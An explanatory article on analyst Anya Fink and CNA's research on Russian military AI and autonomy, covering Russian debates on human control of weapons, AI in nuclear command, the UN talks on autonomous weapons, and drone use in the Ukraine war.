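# Anya Fink on Russian military AI and autonomy

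## Anya Fink, CNA and how the research was done

Anya Loukianova Fink is an American analyst of Russian military thought, meaning what Russian officers, officials and military scientists write about future wars and how to prepare for them. Most of her work concerns nuclear weapons and deterrence. Her work on artificial intelligence (AI) comes mainly from one project at CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre near Washington that serves the US Navy and other defence agencies. In 2020 and 2021 a team there surveyed Russia's civilian and military work on AI and autonomous machines. The project's main publication, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, came out nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fink is the third of its eight authors.

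### Career

Fink worked on nuclear policy before she turned to AI. The European Leadership Network's undated profile, *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink*, lists early posts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where she worked on nuclear and missile proliferation in Russia and Eurasia, and at the Stanley Foundation, where she worked on the security of nuclear materials. She then spent a year as a fellow at RAND, a policy research institute, reading Russian military writings about how conflicts escalate. Next she held a fellowship in the US Senate, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anya Loukianova Fink* places in the office of Senator Joe Donnelly. She took her doctorate in international security and economic policy at the University of Maryland and was a research associate there from 2009 to 2023, according to the UMD School of Public Policy. She speaks Russian with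 native fluency and has spent her career working with Russian-language sources.

Fink had joined CNA by July 2020. The European Leadership Network describes her research there as covering Russian strategy, deterrence, military thought and nuclear weapons. The list does not include AI, which suggests that it is not a main focus of her work overall.

By November 2024 she had moved to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan staff that briefs members of Congress. Its paper *Russia's Nuclear and Coercive Signaling During the War in Ukraine* (2024) gives her title as Analyst in U.S. Defense Policy. The paper covers Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats and his revision of the conditions for nuclear use, and does not mention AI. Brooklyn Law School's library guide *CRS reports* lists another of her CRS papers, dated 1 May 2025, on nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia.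 CRS also covers autonomous weapons, but its paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such weapons is by another analyst, Kelley Sayler. On this evidence, Fink wrote about Russian military AI only while she was at CNA.

### What JAIC wanted and how the team worked

The client was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon office in charge of spreading AI through the US armed forces. CNA's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, describes the task as mapping and assessing the Russian AI "ecosystem": the ministries, state companies, universities, private firms and military laboratories involved, and the links between them. CNA also hoped to give others a baseline for judging later Russian developments. A map of this sort records who has announced what, who pays and who works with whom, but a team reading documents in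 Virginia was poorly placed to determine whether the equipment works.

The researchers began with a newsletter, which they published roughly every two weeks. Issue 5 is dated 1 July 2020, so the first probably appeared in early May. Issue 20 followed on 16 February 2021, and there had been more than twenty issues by the time the report came out that May. The newsletter continued after the report, with autonomy added to its title, but came out much less often. Issue 23 did not appear until October 2021.

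Each issue collected short news items on government, the armed forces, business and education, and closed with a longer "spotlight" on one organisation or machine. Military news was a minority of the content, with two of the fourteen items in issue 5 and four of the nineteen in issue 20. Edmonds and colleagues used the newsletters to work out how the bodies related to one another and where they needed to do more research. The report that followed opens with a general chapter on Russian power, for readers who know AI better than they know Russia, then covers law and governance, the AI sector, education, private companies, the military and international cooperation. The military chapter fills about 75 of the roughly 180 pages of main text.

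### One newsletter entry

An entry in issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) is a good example of the raw material. It relayed two Russian articles, both from 17 June 2020, under a heading about AI in military manufacturing and automated control systems.

The first came from the military news site Voennoe.rf and concerned engines for the Yak-130, a jet trainer. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, had joined with Zyfra, a company that makes AI for industry, to develop software that would reduce the number of physical tests. Engineers enter data about an engine's new components and assembly conditions into a mathematical model. The software then creates a digital twin of the finished engine, and the AI predicts whether the engine would pass its physical tests.

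The second article, in the newspaper Izvestiya, discussed a plan for the Ka-52M attack helicopter to direct drones in flight. The helicopter and drones could become part of a larger network, with all targeting data flowing into one automated control system. This is the Russian term for the software and communications that give commanders the information they need to direct troops and weapons. AI in that system would help match forces to a given combat task.

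The two references follow the summary, and a paragraph of CNA's own commentary comes after them. CNA explained that the AI in such control systems helps to analyse incoming intelligence and a human operator makes the decision. The systems were still in development and testing, and some tests had begun in 2018.

An entry like this is good evidence that Russian media reported a project between Rostec and Zyfra, and decent evidence that Russian military experts in mid-2020 were discussing AI as an aid to allocating forces. It is not evidence that the engine software ever made a test unnecessary, or that a helicopter, a drone and a control system ever exchanged messages. In the opening sentence Russian companies "have reportedly used" AI for both purposes, but the details that follow concern a "proposed system" and a "proposed plan", so a reader who stopped at the first sentence would think the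 technology already worked. The commentary corrects this, although it gives no separate source for the 2018 tests.

### The limits of the sources

Edmonds and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They drew on laws, official statements, companies' product information, professional military journals, conference proceedings and the Russian press, and they warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in these sources do not necessarily understand it. They consulted CNA's own Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help judge the technical significance of what they read, but still told readers not to treat the result as a technical review. They also noted that the mix of sources varied by chapter. The government chapter could draw on many official documents, while the military chapter, which a defence reader turns to first, relied more on news reports and therefore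 rests on weaker evidence.

In October 2021, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* covered a plan by Roscosmos, the state space agency, to study using robots to guard its facilities. The budget was 564,500 rubles, about $7,500, and CNA inferred from this small sum that the study was exploratory and that nobody was building anything yet. The inference is sound, but readers can't trace the figure because the item's references repeat those of the previous item, which was about a space station.

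Some entries depend on a single person. The long account of Russia's drone units in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) relays one article by the military journalist Aleksei Ramm, including his figure of more than 1,500 drones in the Ground Forces. What appears to be the same aircraft is called the "Orion-30" at first and the "Orlan-30" shortly afterwards. A team on a two-week cycle will probably make small slips like this, but they are a reason to prefer the report to the newsletters where both cover the same ground.

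Open Russian sources contained admissions of failure as well as boasts. The same February 2021 issue reports the government's announcement that it would dismiss 10 of its 62 deputy heads for digital transformation because they had failed at their tasks, which included AI projects. In issue 5, the software executive Natalia Kasperskaya complains that the state's digital programme changes its goals too often to achieve anything. Admissions like these deserve more trust than product announcements because the speakers had less to gain from them. Researchers reading the press will mostly miss secret programmes and failures that nobody had a reason to publicise.

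### Whose findings are they?

The 2021 report has eight authors. Jeffrey Edmonds comes first, followed by Samuel Bendett and then Fink. The other five are Mary Chesnut, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. The title page, table of contents and methodology chapter don't identify who wrote which part. A footnote gives a partial clue for the opening chapter on Russian power, which draws on an earlier CNA paper by Kofman and others, but it gives no similar clue about Fink's contribution.

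Edmonds, Bendett and Fink probably led the work. Their names are listed first and out of alphabetical order, while the other five run alphabetically from Chesnut to Waller. The same three are also the contacts on CNA's project page. It is not known who drafted particular parts, such as the pages on command and control.

Authorship of the newsletters is less clear. Their covers credit only the Russia Studies Program, the CNA group the team belonged to. The government cataloguing form at the front of issue 5 gives the author as "The Russia Studies Program (Anya Fink)", but the issue reads as though several people wrote it. Some entries give the Russian headline first with an English translation in brackets, and others do the reverse. Two of the education items also carry almost identical commentary, so somebody was reusing standard text. Fink may have written much of the issue, edited it, or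 simply been responsible for sending it out.

CNA presented the report as the institution's "best opinion" at the time of issue, not necessarily the sponsor's. It is fairest to credit the report's findings to all eight authors and the newsletters to CNA, and to credit Fink individually only for work she signed alone, such as her review of the Russian military scientist Vasily Burenok. She put her name to the joint findings, but that does not show that she originated any particular one or would have worded it the same way on her own.

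### AI, automation and autonomy

Russian officials and journalists use the words "automation", "AI" and "autonomy" loosely, and American ones often do too. Automation means that a machine follows fixed rules that people wrote. AI is software for tasks that would otherwise need human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, and most of it now works by learning patterns from large numbers of examples. Autonomy is how much a machine does without an operator. It need not involve AI, and much AI involves no autonomy. The software for the Yak-130 engine, for example, only makes predictions for engineers.

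The usual reference point for autonomy in weapons is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that let an operator watch and intervene to stop an attack, because they do not need the operator's input to proceed. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach, provided that a person chooses the target.

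The line between the two categories depends on what counts as choosing a target. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. So if an operator picks out a column of tanks and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to attack any tank it finds of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

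The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the same scheme in the more familiar terms of a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (autonomous under supervision) and "out of the loop" (fully autonomous). It also explains that these definitions depend on the operator's role and very little on technical sophistication. A crude device can therefore be autonomous and a very advanced one semi-autonomous. To classify a Russian drone, an analyst has to know whether a person or the machine picks the target, which can't be determined from a newspaper report that the drone contains "elements of artificial intelligence".

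The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous systems before formal development and again before they enter service. No agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon exists, so the directive serves as a standard for assessing Russian systems. It is an American document, however, and does not describe how Russian officers themselves divide up the subject.

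When the CNA team was writing, the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* was in force, with administrative amendments from 2017. A new version replaced it in 2023. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the order allowed 90 days for the update, until early September, and required a review every year after that.

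## 2021: Russian military thinking on AI, human control and nuclear weapons

Fink's only single-author piece on military AI is *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021). It reviews an article that Major General Vasily Burenok published in April 2021 in Military Thought, the journal of the Russian General Staff. The review came out in November, six months after the CNA report. Burenok, a reserve officer, heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and used to run a Ministry of Defence (MOD) institute that studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy. An earlier CNA report, which Fink wrote with Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds in 2020, covers how Russia would manage the escalation of a conflict and discusses Burenok's research on using precision strikes to do so.

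### Burenok on automation and intellectualization

Burenok complains of a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing to apply the term AI to anything with simple programming. He thinks this is harmful because people who misunderstand AI may never build it. He therefore distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules, from "intellectualization". An intellectualized system can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using incomplete and mixed information, as the situation changes. It also learns, and can reprogram itself for situations its algorithms do not cover.

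By this test, an air defence computer that assigns the nearest launcher to each incoming missile is automated, however fast it works. It would count as intellectualized if it worked out its own way to deal with an unfamiliar decoy. Much of what engineers ordinarily call AI, such as an image recogniser that learned from examples before delivery and stays fixed in service, would only partly meet this test. But Burenok thinks it would be wasteful to build a machine that can do everything a person can, and he expects AI systems to have narrow tasks, as automated ones do.

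Other Russian writers use the term more loosely, and Edmonds and colleagues found no official definition. In one military journal, it refers to AI that performs creative functions normally left to people. A 2008 description covers systems that human experts build in advance and store in databases. Burenok would probably class these as automation.

Burenok argues that algorithms are easier to build for weapons than for command and control, the work of gathering information, deciding and directing forces. A weapon has a limited job, while a commander has incomplete information about a complicated situation. He holds that similar situations do not recur in combat, so nobody can write algorithms for every case. Automation can therefore only prepare information for the commander, who still decides.

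This is a good argument against fixed rules, but it is also a problem for systems that learn, which need many comparable examples. Burenok and two co-authors had already written in a 2018 article, cited by Edmonds and colleagues, that a lack of training data keeps AI from producing resourceful or high-risk solutions. Later evidence supports his ranking. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* puts target recognition and guidance ahead of the text analysis that staff work requires. It attributes the gap partly to data, as Burenok would, but also to a shortage of certified software and to organisational barriers.

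Burenok lists nine military uses for AI, from equipment maintenance and logistics to propaganda and forecasting an enemy's actions. He then names five problems that Russia and everyone else still have to solve:

1. Collecting knowledge about the world's political and military situation, including its psychological side, and putting it into a form that a computer can use to identify threats.
2. Modelling how people reason from mixed information in combat, and turning those models into working programs.
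3. Letting people and machines communicate in ordinary language, including informal orders given when lives are at risk.
4. Planning and controlling combat with algorithms that combine stored knowledge with a constant flow of reconnaissance, maps, weather reports and other data.
5. Training systems while they are at work, so that they accumulate skills and apply them more generally.

The third problem is smaller than it was in 2021 because chatbots have since made ordinary conversation with a machine routine, although an order shouted under fire is harder for a machine to interpret. The second and fourth problems are parts of the command problem already discussed.

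Burenok ends the article by warning that a designer who lets any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is taking "a very risky path" on behalf of all humanity, with consequences that nobody yet fully understands. But he also says that the ability to learn and reprogram itself is what separates true AI from automation. He is therefore urging Russia to build something whose defining feature he considers dangerous, and the only solution he offers is "responsibility in creation".

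Fink's review is mostly summary, with brief comments of her own. She values Burenok as a serious writer on a subject that mostly gets "breathless" press coverage, and she calls his five challenges daunting. She points out that he names China as a leader in AI but discusses only American programmes, and that he avoids comparing them with Russia's. She adds that a direct military comparison is very difficult because the countries want different capabilities, but that Russia's civilian AI sector is smaller than those of the United States and China. She concludes that if Burenok is right, these technologies will spread throughout the armed forces and Military Thought will publish more serious work on them. She does not endorse his definition of AI or judge whether his five challenges are the right ones.

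### The dispute over human control

Burenok's worry about machines that set their own course is part of a wider Russian argument, which Edmonds and colleagues describe. President Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that weapons with AI would probably determine the outcome of future combat, but that AI would never replace people. He called AI systems "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, a deputy defence minister in 2018, argued that new technologies will not work without humans because humans create them. This argument is weak because people also make landmines, which explode without anyone operating them.

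In January 2021, Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, took the opposite view. He wrote that military robots would inevitably move from human control to greater autonomy, and that Russia must plan for it. Edmonds and colleagues trace this sense of inevitability to Russian beliefs about US and Chinese intentions. Even officers who distrust autonomous weapons may want them if they expect adversaries to use them.

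The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Zarudnitsky describes a change from controlling a robot to setting it tasks, so a person still chooses the task. In 2020, Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation (a state body modelled on the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA), said that robots would gradually replace soldiers in combat while a person set their tasks and controlled their actions. None of these men explains how much a machine may decide once it has its orders. Edmonds and colleagues could not find where, in Russian military thinking, human control would end and independent action begin.

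The authors cite a January 2021 article in Military Thought by Colonels Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov for the idea that networked AI systems could one day replace people entirely at the tactical level and somewhat above it. On nuclear weapons, the colonels want AI to do the analysis and people to make the final decision. They come close to defining where people should keep control, but leave open the levels of command between these two.

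Russian terminology makes it harder to give a clearer answer. The MOD's encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that acts on information from its surroundings "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop", without distinguishing armed systems from unarmed ones. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear taxonomy of autonomy and no firm boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. US policy distinguishes the two by who selects the target. Edmonds and colleagues instead used a Western scheme to sort Russian projects, and acknowledged that the whole field struggles with these definitions.

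*Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) reproduces the MOD's working definition of an autonomous weapons system. The definition covers uncrewed equipment, other than munitions, that works by remote control, autonomously or by a mixture of the two. Read literally, it includes a drone that a pilot steers by radio. It appears to exclude a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. The American definition can exclude the drone and include the loitering munition.

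Nadibaidze, then a doctoral researcher, also found Russian views on full autonomy contradictory. Her study is only partly independent of Fink's review and the CNA report, since it cites both and uses the same kinds of open sources. She gives more attention to why Russians want these systems. Russia has a very long border to guard, falling numbers of military personnel and a smaller defence budget than the United States or China, and its leaders see advanced technology as a mark of great-power status. She also describes a moral argument for autonomy, that robots would spare soldiers' lives, which carries weight in a country that remembers its losses in the Second World War.

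She contrasts this with a Russian distrust of machines in important decisions. Putin said in 2020 that AI could not be president because it has no heart, soul or conscience. Russians also remember Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of a nuclear attack to be a false alarm.

### Why nuclear forces need faster warning

Edmonds and colleagues attribute Russia's interest in AI for its nuclear forces to the fear that a US first strike might succeed. During the Cold War, each side could expect to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Both arsenals are now much smaller. Russian analysts imagine the United States using long-range precision weapons, cyberattacks and space systems against Russia's leaders, command system and nuclear forces. In this scenario, US missile defences would then shoot down many of the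 few warheads Russia could still fire. If the rest could not do unacceptable damage, the United States would have an incentive to strike first.

Missile defence matters more against a small surviving force. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a first strike destroys 90 per cent of Russia's warheads, that US defences can shoot down 80 of those fired back, and that 50 must get through to do unacceptable damage.

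| Invented case | Warheads before the attack | Fired back | Shot down | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large arsenal | 5,000 | 500 | 80 | 420 |
| Small arsenal | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Small arsenal, first strike destroys 95 per cent | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small arsenal, 800 warheads fired before the strike lands | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 720 |

The same defence barely affects the large arsenal's retaliation but defeats the small one's, because a fixed number of interceptors stops a larger share of a smaller salvo.

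In the third case, slightly better targeting removes the deterrent altogether. Russia's most survivable nuclear weapons are road-mobile missiles, whereas the United States relies most on submarines. Russian officers therefore worry about any technology that makes land-based launchers easier to find, particularly reconnaissance satellites.

The last case is launch on warning, which means firing on signs of an incoming attack, before it lands. Edmonds and colleagues think Russia arguably adopts this posture because it fears for the survival of its forces, and that its declared policy seems to confirm this. The posture restores the number of weapons Russia could fire in retaliation, but it leaves leaders very little time to decide and makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

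Because time is so short, Russian writers want AI to assess incoming threats, predict damage, help protect forces from the strike and plan the retaliation. In February 2021, the press reported on an AI upgrade for the radars that warn of missile attack, but stressed that no part of the system would "think" on its own. The National Defence Management Centre, the MOD's main command post in a crisis, could also use AI to collect and analyse information for decision-makers.

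However, faster analysis is not necessarily more accurate. Burenok's point about command applies especially here, because nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack from which a system could learn. It also applies to his earlier subject, the limited precision strike meant to stop a war from escalating. Such a strike works only if leaders correctly judge how the opponent will react, and AI could inform that judgement but could not safely replace it.

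The authors describe Moscow's view of US attack and defence capabilities as "hyperbolic". They are explaining Russian behaviour, not concluding that a US first strike would work. Moscow's fear has lasted, though, and Putin was still blaming the current arms race on the 2002 US withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences.

Suspicion also shapes how Russians read American debates about nuclear AI. Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov discussed *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 article in which two American writers argued for an automated US system. They did not mention that Lieutenant General Shanahan, then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had publicly rejected the article's reasoning that September. Edmonds and colleagues, whose report the Center commissioned, pointed out the omission.

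### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia inherited its own "dead hand" from the Soviet Union, which built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed or cut off the country's leaders. Analysts believe the system is still in use. Leaders switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors then monitor for signs that a nuclear attack is under way. If the leadership can no longer act, the system can order the remaining forces to launch.

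Perimeter was also meant to give leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, since they would know that retaliation would follow in any case. This counters the pressure that launch on warning creates.

According to Edmonds and colleagues, Perimeter probably includes a human command unit, which compares what the sensors report with the authority that leaders have delegated to it. They infer that its designers wanted some automation because people make mistakes under time pressure, but stopped short of full automation because a machine acting alone could make a catastrophic mistake. The inference is reasonable if the human unit exists, but Perimeter's details are secret, and Edmonds and colleagues use the words "believed" and "supposedly". A Soviet design choice is also limited evidence of what Russian leaders would choose now. The statements from 2020 and 2021 that people must make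 the final nuclear decision are more recent, and they are consistent with that choice.

The new nuclear weapons that Putin announced in 2018 use autonomy for a different purpose. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered, torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle with a large nuclear warhead. A submarine would release it to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets in retaliation. Edmonds and colleagues could not tell whether it uses machine learning, but noted that plotting a route through open water is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the sea floor. If people choose the target city before launch, Poseidon steers itself but does not select what to attack.

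The authors list guidance as the AI or autonomy feature of all five systems they examined. The lead designer of the Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres towards its target at hypersonic speed, said that it calculates its route before launch and that even the Russians firing it do not know the path. The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile designed to loiter for very long periods. The military journalist Aleksei Ramm doubted that satellite navigation alone would be enough to guide it over water, and did not know what else it would use. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the weapons decides whether to start a nuclear attack.

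### Russia and a treaty on autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. According to Edmonds and colleagues, Russia gave three reasons for opposing new binding rules. It argued that there was no agreed definition of LAWS and a hasty one might restrict useful civilian technology, that existing humanitarian law already covered such weapons, and that a ban was premature because the weapons did not yet exist.

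Russia accepted in principle that people should keep meaningful control over future systems, but the authors doubted that states could agree on what "meaningful" requires. They thought Russia's real motives were to protect a budget priority, to keep its sovereign right to build the weapons it chooses, and to avoid restrictions in a field it had entered late. They also judged that Russia, unlike the United States, would not cooperate even on defining the subject. Russia tried to postpone the September 2020 meeting, then did not attend.

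That last judgement is a little too strong, because Nadibaidze cites a Russian paper, submitted to the talks, on how to develop a working definition. The definition Russia wanted is a more serious problem, since its delegates insisted on discussing only "fully autonomous" systems. If only those count, and none exist, the talks cover no weapon that Russia owns or is testing.

At home, officials made bolder claims. In May 2021 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously. Edmonds and colleagues report that critics call Russia's position hypocritical. Nadibaidze more generously takes the contradiction as a sign that diplomats, politicians and officers had not agreed on the question. Both may be partly right, and Shoigu may simply have exaggerated.

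The CNA authors expected Russia to keep opposing limits for as long as autonomous systems remained a defence priority, and so far it has. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* finds that Russia still argues that existing law is enough, with human decision-makers answerable for any breaches. Computer Weekly lists Russia among the five states that voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Russia opposed a broader resolution on military AI in 2025, as did Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier.

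Most governments want to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for the resolution in November 2025, with 8 abstentions. But such resolutions are not binding, and the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision there.

Russia used that power at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the first day. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak and forced delegates to meet informally all week. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of Russia's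 views on autonomous weapons, and the wording of the outcome is a better guide. By Rauf's account, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but not to negotiate one, and they removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

Kommersant's *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted rules quickly and that the United States, Russia and Israel resisted. States have not decided whether any future rules will be legally binding. Rauf expects that if the next two years produce little progress, the states that most want a treaty will consider negotiating one outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto.

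## 2022 to 2026: The war in Ukraine, sanctions and the test of the forecasts

Three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the newsletter that Edmonds and colleagues had started in 2020 ran a short item on how American sanctions might affect Russian technology. It cited an Izvestiya report of 1 February 2022 that Sberbank, a state-controlled bank central to Russia's AI plans, had rehearsed losing its foreign software and electronics, including products from Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. The results were unknown, but the experts Izvestiya quoted expected more trouble with hardware than with software, because Russian factories could not make enough hardware.

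### Forecasts before the invasion

In *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, published on 2 February, Edmonds and Bendett (2022) forecast that aerial drones would play a large part in a Russian invasion, and uncrewed ground and underwater vehicles a small one. Russia had more than 2,000 drones, and the most common was the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance aircraft with a range of up to 120 kilometres. Such drones would serve in what Russian officers call reconnaissance-fire complexes, which link sensors and artillery to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Ground robots looked less useful because their operators had to stay close to them. The Uran-9 combat robot also had trouble with its communications and its gun when Russia tested it in Syria.

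Edmonds and Bendett expected more from armed drones. Russian forces had used armed versions of the Orlan-10 and the larger Forpost in a 2021 exercise, and the authors thought these gave Russia a significant ability to attack ground targets. They expected the Orion, a larger armed drone, to play only a limited role because few were in service.

According to the newsletter of 21 February, the Orion's maker, Kronshtadt, planned to fly a long-range successor called the Sirius in May 2022 and perhaps to mass-produce it from 2023. It also had state contracts for preliminary designs of the Grom, a combat drone that would release swarms of smaller ones. Kronshtadt said it built its drones from domestic components, with no high-tech imports.

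### Drones and AI in the first year of the war

In September 2022 CNA's Russia Studies Program published a short reflection on the subject of the 2021 report by Edmonds and colleagues. Unnamed analysts who had worked on that report wrote it, so Fink's share is unknown. It is informed opinion from people who had followed the subject for more than two years, but they deliberately left out most references, so readers cannot check it source by source.

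The analysts confirmed the importance of reconnaissance drones, which had helped Russian artillery and missile units find and hit targets with "some effectiveness". But Ukrainian defences had destroyed many of them, leaving gaps in what Russian forces could see. Russia had used demining robots only piecemeal and had sent no combat ground robots or autonomous vessels, much as Edmonds and Bendett had forecast.

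Their hopes for armed drones fared worse. Russia had a serious shortage of long-range strike drones and appeared to be turning to Iran for them. The analysts expected sanctions to prolong the shortage.

Volunteers supplied Russian troops with commercial quadcopters, such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, and trained people to fly them. Soldiers used the quadcopters to find targets and drop small munitions. The MOD had confirmed in January 2021 that it would buy quadcopters in large numbers for every service, so the need for volunteers suggests its purchases were too small or too slow.

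The analysts searched open sources for Russian use of AI in Ukraine and found none, although Russia had emphasised AI for analysing data and making decisions before the war. They cautioned that AI usually lacks visible signs. A photograph can show a new antenna on a drone, but not whether software or a person recognised the target. Russia may therefore have been using AI without outsiders being able to see it.

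In March 2023, Edmonds and Bendett (2023) returned to the drone shortage in *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine*, describing how Russian forces were making do with cheap and foreign models. CNA (2023) explained in a summary of the report that Russian units often responded too slowly to hit moving targets that drones had found. Armed drones would have shortened the delay because they can attack the targets they find.

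Fink does not appear to have given any interviews or panel talks about drones in Ukraine. Bendett discussed them with his colleague Michael Petersen on a CNA podcast (2025) and in an interview in August 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute where Bendett also holds a post, announced the interview in *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026).

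### How sanctions reached the AI sector

The effects on hardware began within weeks. On 21 March 2022 the newsletter by Edmonds and colleagues reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, planned to stop shipments to Russia. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin took charge of a headquarters for countering sanctions and called for import substitution, replacing foreign goods with domestic ones, as normal business practice. By September the CNA analysts thought the government would struggle to replace even its ordinary computers without Western hardware and software, let alone build AI systems.

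Companies also had to replace foreign software with Russian or open-source programs. This was disruptive, but they had been subject to import-substitution rules since 2014, so sanctions mostly forced them to do planned work much faster.

The loss of technical specialists was harder to remedy. Their emigration was already a serious problem before the war, which made it far worse. Tax exemptions and cheap mortgages had not kept them at home. Officials and companies considered bringing back a Soviet rule that would make state-funded graduates work for three years at organisations chosen for them. The analysts did not say how many specialists had left.

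Russia also lost foreign partners. The United States, the European Union and South Korea restricted technology sharing so tightly that joint work on AI became largely impossible. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped establish the Skolkovo technology centre near Moscow, withdrew, as did Samsung. China had not joined the sanctions, but Huawei partly withdrew from Russia because it feared that the United States would punish it.

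For these reasons the analysts called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak". The 2021 report had already described a technological breakthrough as unlikely, with little chance of Russia's civilian AI sector matching those of the United States or China in the medium term. The analysts now thought sanctions and emigration had set that sector back much further. But they expected the Chinese market to make up for some of the lost imports and saw no sign that the government had given up its ambitions.

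In August 2022 the MOD announced a department for putting AI into weapons, which was meant to coordinate research scattered across the ministry, its institutes and the defence companies. The analysts thought it might become central to both policy and the work itself.

### The shortage of strike drones ended

Bondar (2026) tests these judgements most fully in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study published in April. She read Russian policy documents, followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, interviewed Ukrainian military personnel and used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from recovered Russian weapons. Such parts are better evidence than the announcements and news reports that CNA mostly had in 2021, although the public information about them comes from one side in the war.

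The CNA analysts were wrong to expect a lasting shortage of strike drones. Iran first supplied Russia with Shahed drones, then with the expertise to make its own at a plant in Alabuga. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes how Russia now mass-produces them and launches them nightly to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences.

Volunteer engineers in garage workshops developed a cheaper drone, the Molniya, made of foam and plywood. The state then paid to expand production. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a reconnaissance version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The usual estimate for a Lancet is $50,000.

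Official production figures are less helpful. Russia's draft drone strategy sets a target of around 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030, but this doesn't show how many its factories actually make. The MOD claimed in July 2026 to have more than doubled the army's supply of drones compared with 2025, according to the *drone warfare* news page of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

The analysts' doubts do hold for large, reusable armed drones. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage found many American components, despite Kronshtadt's claims in 2022. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that its promised swarms had been used in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Russia instead got most of its new striking power from cheap, expendable drones.

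The analysts also correctly predicted in 2022 that volunteers would have a lasting effect on how Russia uses drones. Project Archangel, which an entrepreneur founded that year, later opened training centres in about 20 cities. The MOD absorbed some elite volunteer units into Rubicon, a combat and training centre it set up in August 2024. In 2025 it created a separate Unmanned Systems Forces branch.

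According to the Irregular Warfare Center, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says that Russia plans to have 165,000 people in the new branch by the end of 2026. But the Kyiv Independent reports that Rubicon lowered its entry standards as it expanded, and that many ordinary brigades lost their own drone units to the new branch.

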